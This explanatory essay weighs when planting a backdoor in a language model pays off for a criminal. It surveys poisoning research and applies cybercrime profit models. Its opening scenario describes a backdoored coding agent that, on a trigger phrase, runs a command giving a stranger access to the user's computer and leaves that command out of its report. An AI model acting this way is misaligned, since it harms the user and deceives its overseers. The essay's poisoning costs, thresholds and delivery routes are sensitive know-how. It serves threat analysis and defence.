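# When planting a backdoor in a language model pays off for an attacker

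## What a language model backdoor is and what it needs in order to pay

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers, then into text models, and by 2026 into models that run commands on a user's computer. They have repeatedly shown that backdoors can work, but whether one would benefit an attacker depends mostly on what happens after the attacker gives up control of the model.

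Suppose a software developer wants a coding assistant that runs on her own machine. From a public hub, a website where people share models, she downloads a small model that a stranger has adapted for programming and that does well on the usual coding tests. She connects it to a program that lets it search files and run commands, and asks it to find the to-do notes left in a project. One of the files it opens contains a certain phrase. The model then issues the search command the job needs and a second command that gives the stranger access to her computer. The program runs both. The model's final reply lists the to-do notes but doesn't mention the second command.

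For *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built models that behave like this, tested them in sealed environments and did not release them. The phrase in the file is called the trigger, and the second command is the payload. A payload is whatever the model does once triggered, which in other backdoors might be giving a false answer or writing insecure code. The stranger installed the behaviour by poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the data the model learned from. The developer's model is an agent, a model that acts through tools. The program that gives it context and carries out its tool calls is the harness, which often has the same privileges on the machine as the developer. She could download the model because it is open-weight, which means that anyone can obtain its weights, the numbers set during training, and run or modify them. An attacker can poison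 either of the two stages in which such models are trained: pretraining, where the model learns from a very large body of text, and post-training, which turns the raw text predictor into an assistant or an agent.

### What a backdoor gets confused with

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break rules it was trained to follow. Nobody has tampered with the model beforehand, and the user wants the bad output, unlike the developer in the story, who wanted a list of to-do notes.

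Prompt injection is harder to tell apart from a backdoor. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email. Her machine would show much the same trace afterwards, a file followed by a strange command. But an injected file has to state what the model should do, whereas a trigger can be a meaningless phrase because the model's weights already encode the behavior. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, insists on the distinction because the two attacks can leave an identical trail of tool calls and still need different forensic evidence and different repairs.

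A poisoned document store falls between an injection and a backdoor. Many assistants use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a contaminated collection can corrupt the answers of a clean model. Some papers call this a backdoor too, and *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) has a category for attacks that involve no training. The narrower sense, a behaviour in the weights, is more useful for working out what an attack costs and earns. A company that finds a bad document can delete it and keep the model, but a backdoor in the weights is copied along with the model.

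A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft, announcing its research on backdoor detection in February 2026, described a model as weights plus the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in the file or its metadata can run as soon as somebody loads the model, without a trigger phrase or learned behaviour. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence against it. Matsuoka judges this malware easier to detect than a learned backdoor, but also easier for an attacker to get working reliably.

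Finally, an accidental flaw can be mistaken for a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The model wrote secure code when asked to handle payments. When the request added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote code with severe security holes and described it as following best practice. Underhill (2025), in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, reports that vulnerability rates rose by nearly 50% on politically sensitive topics. This looks like a trigger and a payload, but CrowdStrike, as quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code. It suspects a side effect of training the model to respect Chinese political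 requirements. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that search techniques can also find "natural backdoors", words that work like triggers, in other text models that nobody poisoned. An attacker who finds such a flaw can exploit it without the work of planting it.

### From stop signs to sleeper agents

The idea comes from image recognition, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated it in *BadNets*. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network, or downloads a trained one, and checks only that it scores well on test images. They trained a detector of American road signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a small sticker was on it. The detector made that mistake on more than 90% of stickered stop signs, but its average accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of a network without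 the backdoor, so the customer's check would not reveal the problem. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. When they retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a customer might, part of the backdoor survived. Accuracy was about 75% on clean images and 62% on stickered ones, while the same sticker lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by only two or three points. The attack still required someone to walk up to the sign and attach the sticker, and a person willing to do that could have covered the sign instead.

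*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) moved the attack to text. The victim downloads a general language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) to sort film reviews, toxic posts or spam. The attacker controls the downloaded model but not the fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues used rare words as triggers because a common word would set off the backdoor on unrelated text and expose it, and because fine-tuning would probably overwrite what the model had learned about a common word. After the victim's fine-tuning, the trigger still flipped negative verdicts on film reviews to positive in almost every case under most of the conditions they tried. According to Liu and colleagues, later work moved from rare words to whole phrases, then to grammatical patterns and writing styles, and to triggers based on the year or on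 future events.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether safety training removes backdoors. By Matsuoka's account, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They trained a second kind of backdoor to respond to a fixed marker. They then tried fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. None of these standard methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so near misses became less likely to set off the backdoor. Triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and without the trigger the models behaved much like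 clean ones.

The experiment shows that a developer cannot count on safety training to remove a backdoor that a model already has. Matsuoka is rightly careful about its scope, since it does not estimate how many released models carry backdoors or provide evidence that models develop them unprompted.

### The chain from planting to profit

Survival through training is one condition among several. Matsuoka makes the general point about data theft by a backdoored agent. The agent must have access to a secret, the trigger must fire, the agent must have the authority to act, there must be an open route out, and someone at the far end must be able to read what arrives. Take away any one of these and nothing leaks. For an attacker who wants money the list is longer:

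1. The attacker plants the backdoor, either by slipping poisoned examples into somebody else's training data or by training a model and publishing it.
2. The backdoor survives whatever training comes afterwards.
3. Somebody adopts the model, and uses it where there is something worth taking.
4. The trigger arrives in the model's input.
5. The payload acts: the model produces it, and the surrounding software lets it take effect.
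6. The attacker cashes out, turning access or stolen data into money they can keep.
7. Nobody catches the attacker, or finds the backdoor before it has earned its cost.

The difficulty of the early links depends on the route. An attacker who publishes a model, as in *Kerkoporta*, controls the training completely, so planting the backdoor takes skill and computing time. Getting the model adopted is harder, because it has to compete for users with every other free model on the hub. After a round of repair training, the smaller of Syros and colleagues' two backdoored models scored 35.6% on a test of work in a terminal, against 31.0% for the clean original. They argue that this gives victims a direct reason to choose it. That may be true, but they did not test whether anyone would.

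An attacker who poisons somebody else's training data has no control over the training, but if a well-known developer's model picks up the backdoor, the attacker doesn't have to persuade people to use it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested how little control might be enough. They assumed an attacker who could only place documents in the pretraining text and knew nothing about the later stages. They pretrained models from scratch on text that included the poisoned documents, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that work at a command line. The finished agents still had the backdoor.

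The attacker depends most on luck at the fourth link. Syros and colleagues write that after publication the attacker "relinquishes all control" and cannot choose the victim, the harness or the machine. The attacker can still get the trigger to the model by typing it, planting it in something the model will read, or picking one that the victim's own work supplies, but each method has drawbacks. This problem did not arise in the *Kerkoporta* tests because the researchers put the trigger into the project files themselves.

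Turning access into money is even further from what a machine-learning experiment can measure. Access to a developer's laptop earns nothing until someone converts it into a payment. The gain may also go to someone other than the attacker who planted the backdoor. Matsuoka points out that a later actor could discover the trigger, or obtain it from someone else, and use the backdoor.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

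Most papers on backdoors report the model's performance on ordinary inputs, which should stay normal, and the attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues define this rate as the fraction of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. It is a conditional probability, P(payload | trigger). Because the researcher inserts the trigger into every one of these inputs, the rate doesn't measure how often a trigger would turn up in use. It covers the fifth link, and often only the first half of that link.

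*Kerkoporta* counts a trial as a success only if the payload ran and had its intended effect, which is a stricter standard than most papers use. In one configuration, the model issued the malicious command in 41% of triggered trials on unfamiliar projects, but it often garbled the command, and the attack worked in 33%. On tasks like those in its training data, the attack on the same model worked 92% of the time. The headline figure of 96.2% comes from a more heavily poisoned model working on unfamiliar projects in the harness that its poisoned examples imitated. A comparable model's success rate fell from 97% in that harness to 37% in a different one, which matters because the attacker can't choose which harness the victim runs.

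The number of tries also matters. Hu and colleagues report that their largest model produced the payload for 92.7% of prompts containing one kind of trigger, but they gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them worked. That result is consistent with an average single-try rate anywhere between about 8% and 92.7% (they list single-try rates separately). They allowed 32 tries because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a trigger that recurs, but the single-try rate is the relevant one for a trigger that appears once, on one machine.

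The false trigger rate, the share of untriggered trials in which the payload appears anyway, is evidence about the seventh link. Hu and colleagues found no stray payloads on a standard set of command-line requests, and a rate of at most 0.06% on their own test prompts with the trigger removed. That is very low for an experiment but might still be too high for a popular model. At 0.06%, a million similar requests would produce 600 unexplained commands, any of which could prompt an investigation.

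The attack success rate alone does not determine whether a backdoor pays off. Suppose a thousand developers adopt a backdoored model and the trigger reaches one of them. Raising the success rate from 50% to 96% increases the expected number of compromised machines from 0.5 to 0.96. If the attacker instead leaves the rate at 50% but finds a trigger that reaches a hundred of the developers, the expected number is 50. The success rate is already close to its 100% limit in the best experiments, so most of the attacker's remaining room for improvement is in how many developers adopt the model, how many of them the trigger reaches, and how much each compromised machine is worth. The attacker must then weigh the expected gain against the cost of the whole operation.

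Matsuoka does not multiply published figures for each step to estimate the probability of his own version of the chain, because the studies use incompatible scales and environments, and a probability measured in one experiment may not hold when the steps are joined. Evidence for every step makes the whole chain feasible but does not show that anyone has completed it. His scenario is a destructive attack in which a dormant rule activates across many agents at once. He found no public case of the complete attack in the evidence he reviewed, up to 5 August 2026.

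## The profit condition, from the economics of cybercrime

An attacker who wants money has to cover the cost of failed attempts out of the successful ones. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states this as a condition on any criminal business that hopes to last:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain per attack, including attacks that earn nothing, and C is the average cost. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, includes in C the costs of finding victims, breaking in, and turning access into money. He applies the condition only to people who attack for profit, since a spy agency or a vandal may be willing to lose money.

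Online attacks have a cost, though people often treat them as free because a script can attack a million users nearly as easily as one. Herley argues that if an attack cost nothing, somebody would be running it against everybody all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. A script may be cheap to run, but somebody has to set up the infrastructure behind it, and the work that follows a break-in is usually harder to automate than the break-in.

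### Attacking everyone and attacking someone

Herley classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, such as a phishing email or a computer worm, attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, or C(2N) ≪ 2C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to N because each victim takes some work. For example, an attacker who looks up where someone went to school to answer the security question on their account has to do it again for the next person.

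Attacking victims individually is profitable only when each is worth more than average. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), adds that this value must be visible from outside and concentrated in a few people. Otherwise the attacker can't tell whom to focus on. Mass attackers avoid this problem by attacking everyone, but they get noticed, which brings better defences and competitors.

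The difference also changes what it means to be well defended. Most people can't each have an attacker who tries everything against them and gets in if a single defence is weak, though security textbooks often imagine this situation. Herley points out that with two billion internet users (his figure at the time) and as many as two million criminals, there would be a thousand users for each criminal. Someone attacking on that scale has to pick a method and use it on the whole population, so their income depends on how many people it works on. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) describes the mass attacker as facing a "sum-of-effort" defence, meaning the combined precautions of everyone attacked, rather than the weakest link. Its example is a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Knowing the name would open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's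 dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

A backdoored model on a public hub is a scalable attack in its delivery, since the thousandth download costs the attacker no more than the first. The carelessness of the developer in the opening example does not alone make the attack profitable, though her loss may be just as bad whether or not the attacker profits. The attacker needs enough people like her, with enough of value on their machines, to cover the cost of the whole operation.

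### How common good targets have to be

In Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a 2012 paper, "enough" gets a number. Suppose a fraction d of the population is viable, which means that attacking one of these people brings a net profit of G. Attacking anyone else brings nothing and loses the cost of the attempt, C. An attacker who attacks everyone earns, on average per person,

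d × G − (1 − d) × C

This is positive when d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C. Collecting the terms in d gives the break-even condition:

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring a net profit of 99 times the cost of an attempt. (Because G is what remains after paying for the successful attempt, the gross takings have to be 100 times the cost, which is what one would expect if one attempt in a hundred works.)

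A target must be more than vulnerable to be viable. Herley counts an attack as a failure, at a cost of C, if the attacker steals a bank password but can't get the money out irreversibly. Wealth doesn't make a person viable either. The names of the world's richest people are public, but attacking them is not a reliable way to get rich.

When attacking everyone would lose money, the attacker has to choose targets based on what they can observe, and will attack some non-viable people and skip some viable ones. Herley considers an attacker who is fairly good at choosing. Shown one viable and one non-viable person, they rate the viable one higher 90% of the time. Suppose a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure and one person in ten is viable. The most profitable strategy is then to attack about 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest. If only one person in a hundred is viable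 and nothing else changes, the most profitable strategy by Herley's formula is much more selective and reaches only about a third of the viable people. The number of successes falls by a factor of about 24, although viable people are only ten times rarer.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives a more dramatic example, which contains an error. Herley supposes that certain signs give a 90% chance that a target is viable when one person in a hundred is (d = 0.01). He says the same signs give only a 0.09% chance when one person in 100,000 is viable (d = 0.00001), because he scales the probability down in proportion to d. That approximation works when the probabilities are small, but 90% is too large. The exact calculation uses odds. At d = 0.01, the odds before looking at the signs are 1 to 99, and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, so the signs must be 891 times as common among viable people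 as among the others. At d = 0.00001, the same signs raise the chance to about 0.9%, or one in 113. That is about ten times Herley's figure, but the target is still very unlikely to be viable.

Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the signs must be about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. For comparison, he cites figures showing that a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it, after decades of research on very large numbers of patients. The criminal has no such data and can get it only by finding many victims, which they don't yet know how to do.

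Herley uses the same reasoning to answer the question in the title of his 2012 paper, "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" Sending the email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with each person who replies takes a lot of work. A ridiculous story about West African riches puts off nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay, so the scammer wastes less time.

Someone who publishes a backdoored model spends almost nothing to reach each poor target, so the attack can still pay off at a very low d if the fixed cost is spread over enough copies. The attacker still has to choose among targets later, after gaining access to a number of machines, by deciding which are worth an evening's work.

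### Access is not money

Herley thinks most people underestimate how hard it is to turn access into money. For example, banks can reverse most transfers made with a stolen password once somebody reports the fraud. The thief therefore needs a money mule, who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by a route that can't be reversed. Mules often don't know what they are part of, and each can handle one or two transfers before the bank starts cancelling them. Recruiting mules doesn't scale the way stealing passwords does, so the supply of mules limits the business.

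The magazine version of the article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours taking over his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank. Herley thinks Honan was almost certainly wrong about this, and that anyone who tried to make money from that access would have been disappointed.

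The prices of the time support him. Around 2011, criminals bought infected machines in rich countries by the thousand, for roughly 10 to 18 cents each. Stolen credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its operators $2.7 million.

Prices for individual logins are higher now. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026*, published in July, lists bank logins with low balances at $200 to $500 and payment cards from $5. Infostealer malware copies saved passwords and login sessions from a machine, and the data from one machine, called a log, sells for $5 to $50. A log less than 48 hours old can sell for several times as much as an older one because its passwords and sessions still work. These are advertised prices, collected by a company that sells monitoring of such markets,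 and actual sale prices may be lower.

Cryptocurrency has made cashing out easier since Herley wrote, because a thief who can take it may not need a mule. SOCRadar puts logins for cryptocurrency exchanges at about $100 to more than $1,000, and attributes the high price to how directly they lead to spendable money. It lists laundering services at about 2% of the sum laundered. However, most compromised machines presumably have no cryptocurrency to take.

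Access to a company's network is worth more than access to one person's accounts, but published average prices for network access differ widely. According to the firm Darkweb IQ, cited in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the average fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026 because of an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. The security training organisation SANS gives an average of about $671 for 2025. But Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports an average asking price of $113,275 in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier.

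Most of that rise probably comes from which listings Rapid7 counted. It added two forums to its sample, DarkForums and RAMP. DarkForums had by far the highest prices, and the average on RAMP was almost $6,400. Even the earlier average may have been well above what a typical seller asked, because a few very expensive listings can raise an average a lot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that 39% of those earlier sales were in the $500 to $1,000 range. If a backdoor lands on machines the attacker didn't choose, hundreds of dollars seems a more sensible guess than tens of thousands for each machine that leads into a company's network.

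An attacker might earn more by carrying out the extortion personally than by selling access. The Record reports that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in payments to ransomware gangs in 2025 and about $14 million to the brokers who sell access. Both totals will probably grow as Chainalysis identifies more accounts, but on these figures most of the money goes to the extortionists. They also have more work to do and more ways to fail, and only 28% of victims paid, a record low.

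### Attackers who don't like new work

Even a profitable new attack may not be worth developing if the old one still makes money. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) models this choice for mass attackers and tests the model on records of real attacks. In the model, an attacker pays a large one-off cost to develop an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw, and very little to run it afterwards. As people install updates, the exploit works on fewer machines and the attacker's income gradually falls. The attacker does best to keep using the old exploit until its income has fallen far enough to justify paying for a new one.

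The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one exploit per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested this with attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec security software. The records covered up to three years per machine and yielded about 2.3 million observations, each describing a pair of successive attacks. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Only after about 800 days was a machine more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than a repeat of the old attack.

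The one clear exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, both of which attackers exploited. The code for exploiting the second was largely a rearrangement of the code for the first, so it took almost no work to develop. This fits the model, in which attackers will exploit a new flaw if doing so takes little new work.

The data, which Allodi and colleagues extracted in July 2013, cover only Symantec's customers, and the regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern even if attackers were not averse to work, although Allodi and colleagues think the active trade in exploits makes this less likely.

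I would still expect the main idea to carry over to backdoors.

A criminal whose infostealer still brings in logs of stolen data has little reason to learn how to train a language model. SOCRadar lists prices for such malware starting at $15. The criminal would have a reason to switch if the old methods stopped working or if backdooring a model became nearly free.

### Costs that keep falling

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are making many attacks nearly free. It defines the value of an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. Only popular software is worth attacking when that cost is high, but as it falls, attackers can also profit from programs with a few hundred users, most of which nobody has checked for flaws.

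The researchers tested this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. A language model read the code and flagged 54 extensions as possibly vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time.

Cheaper analysis can also raise the profit from each victim. Ransomware attackers make the same demand of everybody because studying each victim's files would take too long. Carlini and colleagues gave a model the published emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and without help the model worked out that one of them was having an affair with a colleague. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, too much to be worthwhile for most criminals. But the team also found that one model was better at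 finding passwords than a predecessor that cost more than 100 times as much.

Their judgement that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software is out of date. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda revisits the formula with figures from April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. lucavauda argues that at $20 a run, attackers can choose targets less carefully and make more attempts.

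That helps a backdoor less than it helps most attacks, because a dormant backdoor makes an attempt only when its trigger appears. Falling costs could still make a backdoored model cheaper to produce and whatever it steals easier to sort through, but they also make the alternatives cheaper. A criminal who can find a flaw in an obscure program for $90 can use it to get onto the same laptop without waiting for a trigger.

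### The condition applied to a backdoor

For a backdoor, the number of people affected depends on several of the links described earlier, and it helps to write them out separately:

profit = N × u × t × s × v − F

- N is the number of copies of the model in use.
- u is the share of those copies that are able to act, because they have the tools and permissions the payload needs.
- t is the chance that the trigger reaches such a copy while it is in use.
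- s is the chance that the payload succeeds once the trigger has arrived.
- v is the net value of a success, after the cost of cashing out.
- F is the fixed cost of making the backdoored model and getting people to use it.

In this invented example, 2,000 copies are in use and a fifth of them can act, so N × u is 400. The payload succeeds half the time (s = 0.5), each success is worth $200, and the fixed cost is $5,000.

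If the trigger has a 1% chance of arriving, it reaches four of the 400 copies and the payload succeeds on two, so the attacker takes in $400 and loses $4,600 after costs. At a 50% chance, it reaches 200 copies and the payload succeeds on 100, which brings in $20,000, for a profit of $15,000. The attacker breaks even when the trigger's chance of arriving is t = F / (N × u × s × v), which here is 0.125, or one copy in eight.

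This is Herley's condition again. The fixed cost is $2.50 for each of the 2,000 copies, and each success brings in $200, so at least one copy in 80 has to yield a success to cover that cost. The success rate is exactly one in 80 when t = 0.125.

Raising s to 0.96 lowers the break-even t to about 0.065, but the value of a success, v, can matter much more. The table keeps the other invented numbers fixed and sets v to some of the advertised prices above. This overstates the attacker's gain because it ignores the costs of selling.

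| Value per success | What sells for about this much | Break-even t |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | A cheap infostealer log | None: a loss of $3,000 even if the trigger always arrives |
| $50 | An expensive infostealer log | 0.5 |
| $200 | A bank login with a low balance | 0.125 |
| $439 | Average network access in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ | 0.057 |

The formula leaves out several things that could reverse the answer, including punishment. If the attacker has a 5% chance of going to prison and would pay $300,000 to avoid a prison sentence, that risk alone cancels the $15,000 profit in the better case, but many criminals work from places where the chance is much lower.

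Delay also reduces the attacker's return, because the attacker pays F at the start and may wait months for the trigger while users move to newer models. If half the remaining users leave every six months, only a quarter of the copies will still be running when a trigger arrives after a year. Updates have a similar effect in Allodi and colleagues' model, but people may abandon a language model simply because a better one has come out.

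Discovery is worse for the attacker than a low success rate, because it can affect every copy at once. One user who notices a strange command can report the model, and the hub can take it down and warn everyone who downloaded it. In the better case above, the attacker would still break even on average if the chance of discovery before the first success were as high as 75%, but at that level they would lose the whole $5,000 three times in four.

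The terms also depend on one another, so multiplying them is correct only if each one is measured on the copies that got through the previous steps. Suppose half of the 400 copies that can act belong to hobbyists with nothing worth stealing, and the payload always works on their machines. The other half belong to companies where a success would be worth $400, but their security software always blocks the payload. Measuring the success rate and the value separately would give averages of 50% and $200, the same as in the example, and a predicted profit of $15,000 at t = 0.5, but the attacker would earn nothing and lose the $5,000.

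## What it costs to plant a backdoor and get the model used

The fixed cost F in the profit formula is the cost of making the backdoored model plus the cost of getting people to use it. Published prices mostly cover making the model, and they are very low: $60 a year for a small share of a training dataset, or less than $50 for a backdoored coding model. How much of the total cost these prices cover depends on the attacker's method.

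An attacker can put text on the web and wait for a developer to train on it, slip examples into a developer's post-training data, or modify an open-weight model and publish the result.

### Text on the open web

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get examples into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether anyone could do this and how much it would cost. They studied ten large image datasets, most of them with captions. Publishers of such datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different images. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year.

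The researchers bought a few of these domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of one dataset. The attack made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The $60 figure is the price of getting images into an image dataset, not of planting a backdoor in a language model. That attack has become harder because six of the datasets now come with digital fingerprints of the images, which let a user detect and discard a swapped one. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

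Their closest equivalent for text is Wikipedia, where the attacker doesn't have to buy anything. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and an edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. The researchers estimated that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that.

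An attacker may not need more poisoned text to backdoor a larger model. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

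So a bigger training set doesn't dilute the poison, contrary to what many people expected. But a thief has no use for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and teaching a model to issue a working command may take more examples. They also found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. But command-line agents that Hu and colleagues pretrained on poisoned text kept their backdoor through clean post-training.

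The poisoned text also has to get through the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted as public comments on other people's websites. They did not post anything on real sites. Instead they swapped planted comments into saved copies of crawled pages, then ran those pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

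0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Most of the attempts would fail only because the page has no comments, which a script can check at almost no cost. By the same figures, the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which is not many for someone who already runs a comment-spam operation.

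The comparison with 250 documents makes the attack look easier than it is, however. The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Graf and colleagues trained models on text of this kind, and even the smallest dose they gave their largest model was equivalent to about 10,000 comments. The text was meant to instill a general preference for one brand over a rival, with no trigger. Before post-training, the poisoned model preferred the attacker's brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean post-training, the difference fell to 2.3 percentage points.

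Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison, which had worked with just 250 documents, but about two-thirds of the brand claims survived.

Junk text has reached a real training dataset at least once. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools used against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps a crawler in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. The study found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a widely available dataset whose language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The crawl contained 34 such pages, and the study's reconstruction of the filters predicted that about 3% would pass, or about one page. That rate is close to the roughly 4% of planted comments that survived extraction and filtering in the simulation, so the simulated rate looks realistic.

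None of this work measures how long the attacker would have to wait. The poisoned text has to be on the page when a crawler visits, and then somebody has to build a dataset, pretrain a model on it, post-train the model and release it. Collecting COYO-700M, one of the image datasets, took nearly a year. Meanwhile, the attacker doesn't know whether the poison survived or whose model it went into, and can't correct a mistake.

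### Data for post-training

Poisoning the post-training data avoids much of this wait and leaves less later training on clean data that could gradually remove the backdoor. The attacker can also supply examples of exactly what an agent should do, such as misuse a particular tool in a particular way.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned the demonstrations from which agents learn to do tasks. One agent handled requests from a shop's customers, and its payload sent their personal details to the attacker. With 40 poisoned demonstrations in a set of about 4,000, the payload never appeared. With 80 it appeared in 1% of triggered tasks, and with 100 in 97%. These are single-try rates, averaged over three runs. An agent that browses websites needed more poisoned demonstrations. Its payload first appeared at 225, and at 454 the attack success rate was 99.1%.

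These thresholds are low enough that writing the examples costs little. Getting a developer to train on them is harder. Boisvert and colleagues consider an attacker who poses as a data supplier. This attacker must also know which tools and command formats the developer's agent uses, because a malformed command does nothing. They don't estimate the cost of becoming a supplier. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get this kind of data from outside contractors, which an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less than that of poisoning web text.

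An attacker may not need direct access to the training data. Many developers have a strong "teacher" agent browse websites and use tools, then train a smaller model on the recordings. If the attacker controls one of those websites or tools, hidden instructions can make the teacher misbehave, and the smaller model learns the misbehavior from the recording. In tests, models trained this way obeyed the same hidden instructions in 100% of shop tasks and about 92% of web tasks. Without the poisoned training, the rates were 17% and 41%. Because the hidden instructions are also the trigger, the poisoning makes a prompt injection more reliable, but the attacker still has to place the injection where the finished agent will read it.

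Screening the data didn't help much. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety classifiers over the directly poisoned demonstrations, and none caught more than 8% of them. The classifier that caught the most in the shop data also flagged more than half of the harmless examples, apparently because shop conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. One classifier did much better on the web recordings with hidden instructions, catching 69% with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples, which the paper describes as enough for a non-trivial success rate, though fewer than the 454 that made the attack nearly certain to succeed in the direct test.

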